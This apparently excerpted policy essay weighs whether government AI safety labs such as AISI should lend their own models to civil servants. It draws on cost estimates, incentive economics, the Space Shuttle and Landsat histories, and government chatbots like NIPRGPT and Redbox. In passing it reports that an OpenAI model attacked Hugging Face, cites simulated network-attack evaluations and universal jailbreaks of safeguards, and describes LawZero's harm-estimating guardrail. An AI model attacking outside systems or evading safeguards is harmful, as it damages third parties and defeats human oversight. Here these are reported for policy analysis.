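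But Narayan doesn't need AISI to run a service, since the Taskforce could organise one itself. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the new taskforce is to learn from the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, which worked mainly by backing and buying vaccines that companies developed. If it follows that example, it will look for suppliers before turning to a government laboratory.

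### Whether the lab's model would be cheaper

The cost argument depends heavily on which options are compared. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the training programme for a 2026 frontier model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that domestic computers to run a model for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions. Adapting an existing open-weight model to national needs costs only single-digit millions.

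Suppose training a new model costs $300 million, the computers to serve it cost $50 million, and adapting an open-weight model costs $5 million. The table compares what a government would still have to spend in each case.

| Source of the model | Further spending on the model | Computers to serve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New national project | $300 million | $50 million | $350 million |
| Safety lab's existing model | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
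| Adapted open-weight model | $5 million | $50 million | $55 million |

The lab's model appears to save six-sevenths of the cost of a new project but only $5 million compared with an open-weight model, and even that is probably an overestimate. A research model may lack safeguards, or researchers may have trained it to behave badly for an experiment, so the lab would have to prepare a separate version for ordinary users. The figures also leave out the research its engineers would otherwise have done.

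Ministers who preferred the lab's model would therefore need a reason other than price. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which raises questions about their origin and whether Beijing will allow future releases. In July 2026 the American government was reportedly considering restrictions on them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawful copies of the weights and the machines to run them. A foreign government can't easily switch off a copy that another government holds, but the holder may not get the next version.

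A British lab's model would probably trail the leading American models, but that may matter less than it seems. In July AISI and CAISI jointly assessed another model that trails them, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models, running with safeguards disabled, averaged 28.5. That is a large gap in hacking ability, but it is little evidence of how well a model would summarise a consultation or draft a letter.

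Speed could be a better argument than price for deploying a safety lab's own model. The June order took effect within days, but the Turing's first build is not due until late 2027. If a safety lab already had a model running when foreign systems became unavailable, it might be able to give several hundred officials access within a week. Few people would insist on settling the lab's mandate first, and some of those officials would want to keep the tool after the emergency.

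Even when an emergency fallback isn't in use, someone has to install security updates, keep user accounts current and check that departments can switch to it. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* proposes that by the end of this Parliament Britain should have enough computing capacity under its own legal and operational control to keep critical public, scientific and national security work going without foreign frontier models. Whoever ran such a facility would be providing something close to a supported service (stage 3), even if few officials used it on a normal day. The facility could run an adapted open-weight model in an ordinary government data centre, without AISI's involvement.

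### LawZero

The closest current case is LawZero, a non-profit safety lab in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero is not a government agency, but in September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million to build a research AI system, which ministers already describe as sovereign capacity.

LawZero calls the system Scientist AI. Companies increasingly build agents, which pursue goals and take actions on a user's behalf. Scientist AI is instead meant to explain observations and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without having goals of its own. It is also intended to serve as a guardrail for other systems. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. LawZero also hopes the system will help scientists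 form hypotheses and will speed up safety research.

The ministers call this sovereign capacity, which implies that they expect something their countries can use, as well as published research. A guardrail on a ministry's computers would count as deployment, but it would directly apply LawZero's safety work, so it would not be mission creep in the way that a general office assistant might be. A harder case would arise if the funders found that Scientist AI was also good at answering officials' questions and asked for a version that did only that.

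LawZero said at its launch that its non-profit structure would insulate it from market and government pressures. Having no shareholders to demand a commercial product removes much of the market pressure, but the structure gives less protection against governments that provide most of the money. LawZero began with about US$30 million from philanthropic donors, and the new pledge is several times larger. If either government hinted at what it would like to see before the next grant, LawZero could feel considerable pressure to comply.

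Having two governments as funders may help. If a system is to be sovereign for both Canada and Germany, each must be able to run it without the other's permission, which favours giving each country a copy of the model over running one central service at LawZero. The two countries may also want different things, which would give the lab some room to refuse. The pledge is too recent to show whether public money has changed LawZero's research.

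### The case for expecting someone else to build it

In Britain the job of building a sovereign model has so far gone to a company. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reports that Cosine, a London firm founded in 2023 that makes coding agents, was in the Sovereign AI programme's first cohort in April. Cosine plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign from scratch on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and to have it ready to deploy by the end of 2026. Customers would run the model on their own computers and send no data outside. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that BT, Lloyds Banking Group, BAE Systems and others have signed memoranda to help design it, though these are not purchases.

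The civil service is one of the intended markets. techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, which promotes the work of Cosine's partner Telefónica Tech, invites departments to explore how the model could meet their needs. The product is private, although it relies on public computers, so officials could have a British assistant without anyone asking AISI for one. Government funding also suggests that ministers prefer this route. The autumn Budget included a further £140 million to build domestic capability through the Sovereign AI Unit, according to IPPR's *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech*.

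Cosine calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier model, but the small size of its public computing grant makes this doubtful. According to DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the programme offers each startup up to 1 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour). The 16,000 chips that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on would use that up in less than three days. Cosine may still do well at narrower tasks it has collected data for, such as investigating money-laundering alerts or reviewing legal documents.

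A good result from Cosine would weaken the case for borrowing a safety lab's model, but a poor or late one could strengthen it, particularly if AISI had trained its own model by then. AISI's model might well be better than the one ministers had backed for general use, because safety researchers need a model capable enough to show dangerous skills.

The cost of building a frontier model makes it less likely that AISI will ever have its own. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Matching an older model quickly gets cheaper, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A determined state can therefore match last year's model, but it stays behind the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude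 that no state besides the United States and China is on a credible path to building frontier AI independently, and that all but a handful of countries can achieve only partial sovereignty.

They advise the rest to negotiate guaranteed access, pool resources with other countries, and run open-weight or licensed models on domestic computers for sensitive government work. This would spare a safety lab the pressure that comes with owning a frontier model, though the lab might still be asked to host someone else's.

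*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute founded by the former prime minister, also argues against building a national ChatGPT. It accepts the need for some domestic computing power for essential functions but finds frontier-scale models neither feasible nor necessary for most countries. It predicts that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI. That is a good reason not to start a national training project. But if a safety lab had already trained a capable model for research, the same reasoning would favour letting officials use it.

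## Justifying the budget of a safety lab

A safety lab has to win its funding again every few years, and the finance ministry will want to know what the last grant achieved. The lab's best result is harm that did not happen. If AISI finds a flaw in a chatbot's safeguards and the company fixes it before anyone uses it to plan an attack, nobody can prove there would have been an attack. If the lab ran an assistant for civil servants, it could report every week how many people used it and how many hours they saved. A director who has a trained research model may therefore find that lending it to officials is the easiest way to defend the budget, even if the director lacks the appetite for growth that Niskanen described.

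Voters undervalue prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent on preparing for one. Yet they estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Researchers can make such an estimate for floods because floods happen often enough. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so a safety lab can't say how much damage each pound of its budget prevents.

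### Measured and unmeasured work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) explains what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In one of its examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect the pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. A simplified version of the model fits a safety lab that also runs an assistant.

Let t1 be the lab staff's effort on the assistant and t2 their effort on safety research. The sponsor can measure only t1. The burden of this effort on the staff is ½(t1² + t2²) + γt1t2, where γ measures how much the two tasks interfere with each other. At zero they are independent, and near one they compete for the same hours and machines. Staff receive a reward α, such as funding, praise or promotion, for each unit of work on the assistant. Their only incentive to do research is their intrinsic motivation,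 m.

Staff add effort to each task until the burden of one more unit equals its reward, so α = t1 + γt2 and m = t2 + γt1. Solving these equations gives t1 = (α − γm)/(1 − γ²) and t2 = (m − γα)/(1 − γ²), as long as neither is negative. With γ = 0.5 and m = 1, the results are as follows.

| Reward for the assistant (α) | Effort on the assistant (t1) | Effort on research (t2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
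| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, research has stopped, although the staff care about it as much as before. Their total effort has doubled since the first row, so a sponsor who looked only at the assistant would think the lab had improved.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest two remedies, keeping the reward for the measured task low and giving the tasks to different people. Separate teams with their own machines would reduce γ. If γ fell to 0.2, a reward of 2 would still leave research at about 0.63. Moving the assistant to another organization would separate the tasks further. Ministers made this kind of separation in 2023 when they kept public-sector AI out of AISI.

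A supporter of deployment could reply that γ might be negative, because real users reveal faults that researchers would miss. Rewarding the assistant would then increase research too. This may be true of a pilot with forty users whose conversations the researchers read, but it is less likely with thousands of users who mostly contact the lab about routine problems such as forgotten passwords. The model also assumes a fixed staff, but researchers with a high m might leave.

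Public officials seldom earn bonuses for output, so their reward is often a reputation that leads to a better job. Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole studied this motive and applied it to government agencies in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999). Observers judge an official's ability from results that also depend on effort and luck. Suppose ability and luck vary equally. With one task, an extra unit of effort raises the observers' estimate of the official's ability by half a unit. With two tasks, an extra unit of effort on either raises the estimate by only a third of a unit, because the observers also consider the result of the other task. The official therefore has less reason to work hard when given more tasks.

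An unclear mission also makes poor results hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether the agency lacks ability or put its effort into another task. The director of a lab that runs an AI assistant could excuse a year of little research by pointing to the growth in users, and excuse an outage by saying the lab is really a research body. A committee overseeing a lab that only does research can reject both excuses. But being easier to judge also makes a lab's budget easier to cut, so its director may prefer the vaguer mission.

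### A model already paid for

Once a lab has trained a model, it has a large past expense to justify. Suppose, as before, that training cost $300 million. If 100 researchers use the model, that is $3 million per user. If 100,000 officials also use it, the figure falls to about $3,000, although the government has saved nothing. A lab under pressure to show value for money would prefer the lower figure.

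Economists advise ignoring sunk costs, which are past spending that can't be recovered. The $300 million is gone whether or not officials use the model, so they should consider only whether further use is worth its additional cost. This advice can favour deployment, because answering one more question costs almost nothing. But serving one more department may require security checks, more machines and another person on the help desk. If the lab moves researchers into this work, their salaries won't appear as a new expense.

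People also find sunk costs hard to ignore. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets received a discount. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, but the difference faded in the second. Ministers are in a very different position from theatregoers, but if the same pattern held for them, the urge to use a model would be strongest just after training, when it is also closest to the frontier.

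British MPs already make this argument about other scientific equipment. At a July 2026 hearing, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), Freddie van Mierlo asked about the national synchrotron at Harwell, which produces intense light for experiments. The facility might have to reduce its activity because its funding council had a flat budget and rising energy costs. He asked whether it made sense to leave such assets unused after so much investment. Kendall, then still technology secretary, said the final decisions had not yet been made.

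Van Mierlo had a good case because the synchrotron exists to serve visiting scientists, which it can't do while idle. A safety lab's model may have served its purpose once the experiments are over, but that is harder to argue to a committee that has just learned what the model cost.

### The Space Shuttle

The American Space Shuttle shows what can happen when a technical programme wins funding by promising heavy use. After the Moon landings, NASA wanted a reusable spacecraft, and President Nixon's budget office wanted an economic case for it. NASA hired the consultancy Mathematica, where Klaus Heiss and Oskar Morgenstern led the analysis. A reusable vehicle is expensive to develop and, in theory, cheap to fly, so it saves money only if it flies often. In January 1972, Heiss and Morgenstern concluded that a partly reusable design would be worthwhile with about 300 to 360 flights between 1979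 and 1990, or 25 to 30 a year.

NASA had too few payloads of its own for that many flights, so it also needed commercial satellites and nearly all the military's payloads. It gave the Shuttle a larger cargo bay and different wings to satisfy the Air Force. Nixon approved the programme the same month. NASA's leaders may have had little choice, since the budget office was unlikely to pay that much for an experimental vehicle.

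The Space Shuttle first flew in April 1981. When its fourth test flight landed on 4 July 1982, President Reagan announced that the Shuttle would be fully operational from its next flight. A new airliner usually makes hundreds of test flights before carrying passengers. The fifth mission launched two commercial communications satellites that November, and the first fully military mission followed in January 1985. Meanwhile, the government had made the Shuttle its main launcher and begun phasing out its older rockets, so launch customers had few alternatives.

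| Plan or result | Flights a year |
|---|---|
| Needed to justify the cost (1972 analysis) | 25–30 |
| An early NASA plan | About 52 |
| NASA's 1985 projection for 1990 | 24 |
| Flown in 1983 | 4 |
| Flown in 1984 | 5 |
| Flown in 1985, the busiest year | 9 |
| Average, 1981–2011 | 4.5 |

In the early 1970s NASA expected a shuttle flight to cost about $10 million, which is less than $60 million in 2010 prices. Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated in *Shuttle Programme Lifetime Cost* (2011) that the actual cost per flight, including development, was about $1.5 billion.

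On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, traced the accident to a rubber seal that failed in cold weather in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights, but NASA had kept flying while it looked for a solution.

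The commission also found that the country's reliance on the Shuttle had put NASA under relentless pressure to fly more often. Spare parts were so scarce that technicians took them from one orbiter to prepare another, and the simulators could train crews for only 12 to 15 flights a year. NASA had also reduced its safety and quality staff, partly because managers thought routine operations would need less checking. The commission recommended a flight rate that matched NASA's resources. Reagan then stopped the Shuttle from launching most commercial satellites, and the military went back to expendable rockets.

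The problem persisted after NASA reduced the number of missions. In February 2003 the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, again killing seven people. It broke up because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat this as a maintenance matter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for causes as far back as the compromises NASA had made to get the programme approved. It also blamed schedule pressure and the habit of describing the Shuttle as operational when it was still a developmental vehicle.

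The Shuttle is a useful parallel mainly because promises to users can limit engineers' freedom to stop and investigate. If a lab had won its budget by promising 50,000 users, its researchers would find it hard to withdraw the model for three months on the suspicion that it was misleading people. The lab might well meet its target, because computers can serve extra users much more easily than NASA could add flights, but a pause would then disappoint more people. The parallel is imperfect because the Shuttle was not a case of mission creep, as NASA promised to serve outside users from the beginning, and because a failed office assistant would be far less dangerous than a failed spacecraft.

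### How AISI and CAISI have defended their money

The British and American institutes have no users to count, so their supporters have had to defend them in other ways. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) said AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, reached access agreements with the main developers and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also mentioned the size of the technical staff and the international use of Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating models. These facts show that AISI is busy and that others value its work, but they don't measure how much safer it has made anyone.

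The department's other measures didn't capture AISI's work any better. Its only public indicator for trust in technology was the share of adults who had recently seen potentially harmful material online, which fell from 68 to 66 percent between 2024 and 2025. AISI could prevent a biological attack without changing that figure. The report was much more precise about Consult, a government AI tool that analyses responses to public consultations. Consult had saved £200,000 and 2,418 staff hours on three consultations. A minister can quote that saving, even though £200,000 would fund AISI for little more than a day.

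Kendall (2025) told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in a letter that the results of science and technology programmes are often indirect and may take decades to appear. For public services, however, she promised to track the adoption of AI and the roll-out of products such as the GOV.UK App. Her measures for trust in technology covered online safety and cyber security but not AISI. At the July hearing, the committee's chair asked for her most significant achievements, and AISI was not among the three she named. This is weak evidence of indifference, since AISI was set up before she took office, but new services do give ministers something of their own to announce.

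Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a March 2026 parliamentary question about what the government was doing to strengthen AISI's capacity and resources. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave no figures for money or staff. She said AISI was the first body of its kind, that other countries had copied it, and that it coordinated an international network on AI measurement. This is close to the kind of reputation Carpenter thought protects an agency.

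AISI has one measure that comes close to measuring harm prevented. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of the trends report, gives the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safeguards. A longer time suggests the safeguards have improved. AISI can't claim all the credit, because companies have their own reasons to improve safeguards, and the time also depends on the testers' skill. If funding depended on this measure, testers might also spend more time on jailbreaks and less on questions that take years to answer, so the two-task problem can arise even in a lab that has no users.

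In the United States, CAISI's supporters have relied more heavily on arguments about economic competition. When the Commerce Department renamed the center in 2025, its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called it "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for full funding and said that NIST's AI work helped maintain the country's technological edge. The administration's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million. The money is for faster innovation, wider adoption of American AI abroad and "marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors, according to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026).

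ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the same request would cut NIST as a whole by about 55 percent, which makes the increase more striking. CAISI's argument had persuaded the White House, though Congress still had to agree. But that argument could change the center's work. In a presentation that March, NIST (2026) put the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy first among the center's areas of focus. Adoption is easy to count, and a center tasked with promoting it could lend agencies its own model without obviously exceeding its mandate.

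Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, would prefer CAISI to focus on standards. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he told Congress that good standards would help AI spread through many industries. This argument also ties the center to AI adoption, but CAISI can write standards without providing a model to users.

The plainest safety argument for funding CAISI came after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. At a hearing that week, Obernolte told Kratsios that the attack underlined the urgency of CAISI's mission, FedScoop reports. He had earlier withdrawn an amendment to give the center $100 million a year, the amount he favours, because he thought nobody could yet know how much it needed. An accident elsewhere can help a safety lab's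 budget more than a year in which its tests prevented one, much as voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation.

CAISI has also had less chance to show its work since June 2026, when the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their latest models at the time listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. CAISI may have found some in private, but members of Congress can't cite unpublished findings in a budget debate.

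### The abolition of AISI's parent department

In July 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The government published its fact sheet on the changes, *Machinery of Government changes*, eight days after the department's annual report had praised AISI. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and the Government Digital Service to the culture department.

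The move took AISI out of a department that was used to defending research. DSIT had included £240 million for AISI in its research budget for the four years to 2029–30, alongside quantum computing and other work that takes years to produce results. The Cabinet Office teams closest to AISI are responsible for getting the civil service to use AI. If the Cabinet Office had to cut spending, its managers could easily start comparing AISI with projects whose results are reported as hours saved.

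The new arrangement also separated the people responsible for adoption from many of the people who build government AI tools. Dunlop points out in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that neither of the AI minister's two departments contains the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's AI incubator. AISI is now one of the strongest technical teams close to the minister. He could still hire engineers or buy a product, but if AISI had already trained a model, it would be tempting to use that instead because it would be quicker.

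Reorganizations are expensive. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate from the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million to set up, before counting lost productivity. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize at random. For a lab of about a hundred specialists who could earn far more in industry, losing a few might do more damage than a small budget cut.

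*House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that an urgent question in the Lords put pressure on ministers to clarify funding for AI and science. The worst fears for AISI did not come true, at least in its first months under the Cabinet Office. The Treasury provided a further £120 million that October.

### Growth without users

AISI's record is the best argument that a safety lab can keep its funding without deploying anything. The institute did not keep its predecessor's public-service tasks, yet government backing had reached £360 million by mid-2026, according to The Indian Express. That total is cumulative, so by itself it is weak evidence of growth. The £240 million in DSIT's plans is about £60 million a year, which suggests steady funding. The October money is a clearer sign of an increase.

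AISI won this support partly by producing research that officials could use quickly. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. It also works with Britain's security agencies, which can find a warning useful even if they can't assign it a monetary value.

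CAISI did similar work, also without users, but its funding stayed flat. With only two cases, it is hard to be sure why their funding differed, but AISI had closer links to ministers and more freedom to publish. A director worried about the next budget might gain more from protecting those advantages than from opening a help desk.

Neither institute has yet had to defend the cost of a frontier model. A $300 million training run would cost several times AISI's annual budget, and the Treasury would probably want more in return than reports on flaws in companies' products. Research that justifies £60 million a year may not justify that expense, especially if thousands of officials are already asking to use the model.

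## Demand from civil servants for a working assistant

Many officials already use AI at work, with or without permission. One interviewee in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* says many British civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones. A safety lab with its own model could offer them a safer assistant, because their documents would stay on government computers. But governments can also buy assistants from companies, and so far they have mostly preferred to.

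### How a trial becomes a service

Trials often begin because officials have no approved tool. In its 2025 transparency notice for Redbox, an assistant for British civil servants, DSIT explained that the Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT and that departments had no access to Microsoft's Copilot. Redbox gave a small group of officials free, approved access to the same kind of model.

People then get used to the tool. The UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* reports that 58 percent of developers who tried AI coding assistants across 50 departments said they would prefer not to go back to working without one. A separate UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot found an average saving of 26 minutes a day. Such savings are largely users' own estimates, and the trade department's 2025 evaluation of Copilot found no robust evidence that the time savings made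 staff more productive. But the belief may matter more for dependence than the real saving, because an official who thinks an assistant saves two hours a week will object to losing it even if the estimate is wrong.

The wider civil service is less enthusiastic than the people in trials. Civil Service World reports that only about 26 percent of civil servants say AI saves them more than an hour a week. Many of the others may not have a good tool yet, but a lab would probably overestimate demand if it judged by its first volunteers.

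Regular users soon ask for more. Redbox was officially a pilot (stage 2), but it was growing like a supported service (stage 3). In February 2025 it had about 2,000 users and was gaining roughly 150 a week. Its developers were releasing a new version more than once a week while still discussing how to manage it as a permanent service.

By then the tool is harder to withdraw. If a lab wants its machines back for an experiment, ministers in other departments will ask why their staff have lost an assistant that worked. It's usually easier to extend the pilot. The Cabinet Office launched a pilot of Assist, a tool for government communications staff, in November 2023, and more than 200 government organisations now use it. The growth did little harm because the team that built Assist had no research programme to neglect, but a safety lab could follow the same path and neglect its research.

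### Landsat

NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in July 1972 to test whether images from orbit could help people manage farmland, forests and water. The idea came partly from future users. In 1966 the Interior Department, which manages much of America's public land, announced that it wanted such a satellite, and its Geological Survey set up a centre in South Dakota to distribute the images. NASA designed the satellite to last a year, but it worked for more than five.

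Other agencies soon started projects that depended on the images. From 1974 the Agriculture Department worked with NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather satellites, to forecast wheat harvests in the Soviet Union and other foreign countries. Canada, Brazil and Italy built their own receiving stations. NASA launched two more Landsats, in 1975 and 1978.

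The president's budget office still regarded these as experiments and didn't want to pay for a permanent system until users had shown that it was worth the money. Many users hesitated to invest in equipment and training because NASA would not promise to keep supplying images. *Viewing the Earth* (1990), by the historian Pamela Mack, describes these disputes. Calling the service experimental seems to have slowed users' growing dependence on it but not stopped it, and the label let everyone put off deciding who should pay.

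In 1979 President Carter assigned NOAA to run Landsat, aiming to move it eventually to private operation. NOAA took over in 1983, eleven years after the first launch. In 1984 Congress passed a law to commercialise the system, and a joint venture called EOSAT won the contract the following year. EOSAT charged as much as $4,400 for a digital image, more than many university researchers could afford, and its sales never came close to paying for new satellites.

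In early 1989 the public money for operating Landsat was about to run out, and NOAA told EOSAT to prepare to switch off the two working satellites. Users and members of Congress protested. Vice President Dan Quayle intervened, and officials found enough money to continue, partly from the agencies that used the images. Both satellites had already outlived their planned three years. NASA could have declared the experiment complete a decade earlier with little fuss, but by 1989 the question of switching off the satellites had reached the White House.

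American forces used Landsat images to make maps in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave the programme another powerful supporter. In 1992 Congress repealed the commercialisation law and returned Landsat to the government. NASA now builds and launches the satellites, while the Geological Survey operates them and gives the images away.

The eventual division of labour suits a research agency well, but it took two decades of argument to reach. NASA also had an advantage over a safety lab, because photographing wheat fields did not take a satellite away from another experiment, while a lab's assistant and its research could need the same chips at the same time. On the other hand, Landsat's users had no close substitute until France launched a rival satellite in 1986. An official who loses an AI assistant can usually get another within weeks, which has made government assistants much easier to shut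 down.

### Four government assistants

Four governments have run assistants of their own. None of them trained the underlying model from scratch.

| Assistant and host | Dates | Users | Origin of the model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT, US Air Force Research Laboratory | June 2024 to December 2025 | Over 700,000 in total | Customised versions of public models | Closed when the Pentagon launched a commercial platform |
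| Redbox, UK Incubator for AI | 2024 to 2025 | Over 6,000 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Closed centrally; one department kept its own version |
| Albert, France's digital agency | From 2023 | A few dozen advisers in the first trial | Open-weight models, adapted by the state | Became mainly a shared service for government developers |
| Pair, Singapore's Open Government Products | From 2023 | Tens of thousands | Commercial models | Continued |

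NIPRGPT is the closest parallel to a safety lab's assistant because a research lab, the Air Force Research Laboratory, developed it. It took its name from the unclassified military network it ran on. At launch, the laboratory called it an "experimental bridge" to use until larger commercial tools had passed the military's security checks. Anyone with a military identity card could register, at no cost to their unit.

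More than 80,000 Air Force and Space Force members had tried NIPRGPT within three months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. After five months, users wanted better features, and some wanted their own copy of the system. Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's head of AI, said in DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot* that she told them they needed a commercial product, which in many cases already existed. She still called NIPRGPT a research experiment at heart and hoped that company tools would vastly surpass it. Wilson and Dunleavy would have expected this attitude from the head of a research team.

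The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance concerns, and some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting money on something they already sold. On 9 December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial models, and the Air Force closed NIPRGPT at the end of that month. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that this was months earlier than planned. Users had three weeks to move their work, and the Air Force gave them no tool for exporting it.

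A laboratory can therefore withdraw an assistant that 700,000 people have used, at least if it has a replacement ready and has said from the start that the service is temporary. But the number who still relied on NIPRGPT was probably far smaller. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025. If both figures are right, most people who tried the chatbot had stopped using it. But Michael may have counted users differently, and a low starting figure made the growth of GenAI.mil look more impressive.

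The government's Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for public services, built Redbox, a chatbot for civil servants. DSIT called it the "thinnest possible wrapper" around GPT, Claude and Gemini. Ministers had hoped for more, and Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, thought it could give government an "institutional memory", according to Computing's *Cabinet Office trials AI chatbot for civil service*. The Incubator announced Redbox's closure on 23 October 2025, according to its *Insights* page. By then departments could get Copilot and Gemini, and the Incubator preferred to work on projects that served the public more directly, as it explains in *Building better government*.

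The minister Ian Murray later defended this decision and several similar ones to Parliament. In a letter reported by Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), he said that newer, widely available platforms had superseded several of the pilots. These included Parlex, a search tool for parliamentary debates with more than 700 active users. Neither closure seems to have caused anything like the protest over Landsat.

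The trade department kept its own version of Redbox. It copied the Incubator's code in 2024 and had the tool running within a month, according to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026). By the time the Incubator retired the code, the department had turned the chatbot into a set of specialised tools, including one that checks advice before it goes to ministers. It renamed the result DBT Assist. A safety lab could also leave its service to its users, but only if it were willing to hand over the model. If the weights were sensitive, it might refuse, and would then have to keep serving those users or cut them off.

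France went further towards a model of its own. Its digital agency, DINUM, adapted open-weight models from Meta and the French company Mistral and ran them itself. In April 2024 the prime minister, Gabriel Attal, presented the resulting tool, Albert, as an aid for advisers at France Services, a network of local offices where people get help with paperwork. The government planned to extend Albert to the whole network that year but did not. DINUM turned it mainly into a shared service that other agencies' developers can connect to their own software. In late 2025 the agency began testing a general assistant based on Mistral's models with about 10,000 officials.

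Pair has had the smoothest history. Open Government Products, a team of engineers within Singapore's government technology agency, built it as a secure way for officials to use commercial models. Building and maintaining such tools is the team's job, so a growing number of users doesn't distract it from other work. The team can also replace the model whenever a company releases a better one, whereas a safety lab that offered its own model would have a stake in keeping that model in use.

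### Buying a better model

For most office work, governments can buy a better assistant than a safety lab could provide. GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. By then it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) had said in February that three million people used the platform, though that figure seems to count everyone with access. A single lab's model can't give officials the second and third opinions that, as *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* from the Air Force's Personnel Center points out, they can get from having three companies' models in one place.

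British departments are also buying AI assistants. Horton (2025) reports in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* that HMRC, the tax authority, started with 32,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and planned to have 50,000 in 2026. At Microsoft's launch price for businesses of $30 per user a month, 50,000 licences would cost $18 million a year, though large customers usually negotiate a discount.

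American agencies have paid almost nothing for commercial assistants. In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each provide their assistants to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents under an agreement that runs until March 2027. No government lab could match these prices, since a single help-desk employee would cost more. The companies presumably hoped to win customers who would later find it hard to leave.

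Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of obtaining a model in *Buy versus Build an LLM*. They warn governments about such introductory offers, because a supplier can end them once a department has built its work around the product. Although several of them helped to build public language models in Singapore and Switzerland, they accept that buying is the fastest way to start and needs the least money at first.

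A government can pay a company for each request to its model, which takes almost no equipment but sends data outside the government's networks. It can also pay for a dedicated copy on approved servers, which takes more work to set up but suits heavy use better. Adapting an open-weight model gives the government control of its own copy. Training a model from scratch gives the most control, but the government then has to keep improving it. The main companies replace or withdraw their models after a few months to about a year, so a government's model can quickly look outdated.

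Keeping the assistant up to date would be a particular problem for a safety lab. An old model can still be useful for research, but officials will compare the assistant with the ones they use at home. To keep these users, the lab might have to train a new model every year, and it would then be choosing its models to please users instead of to answer research questions.

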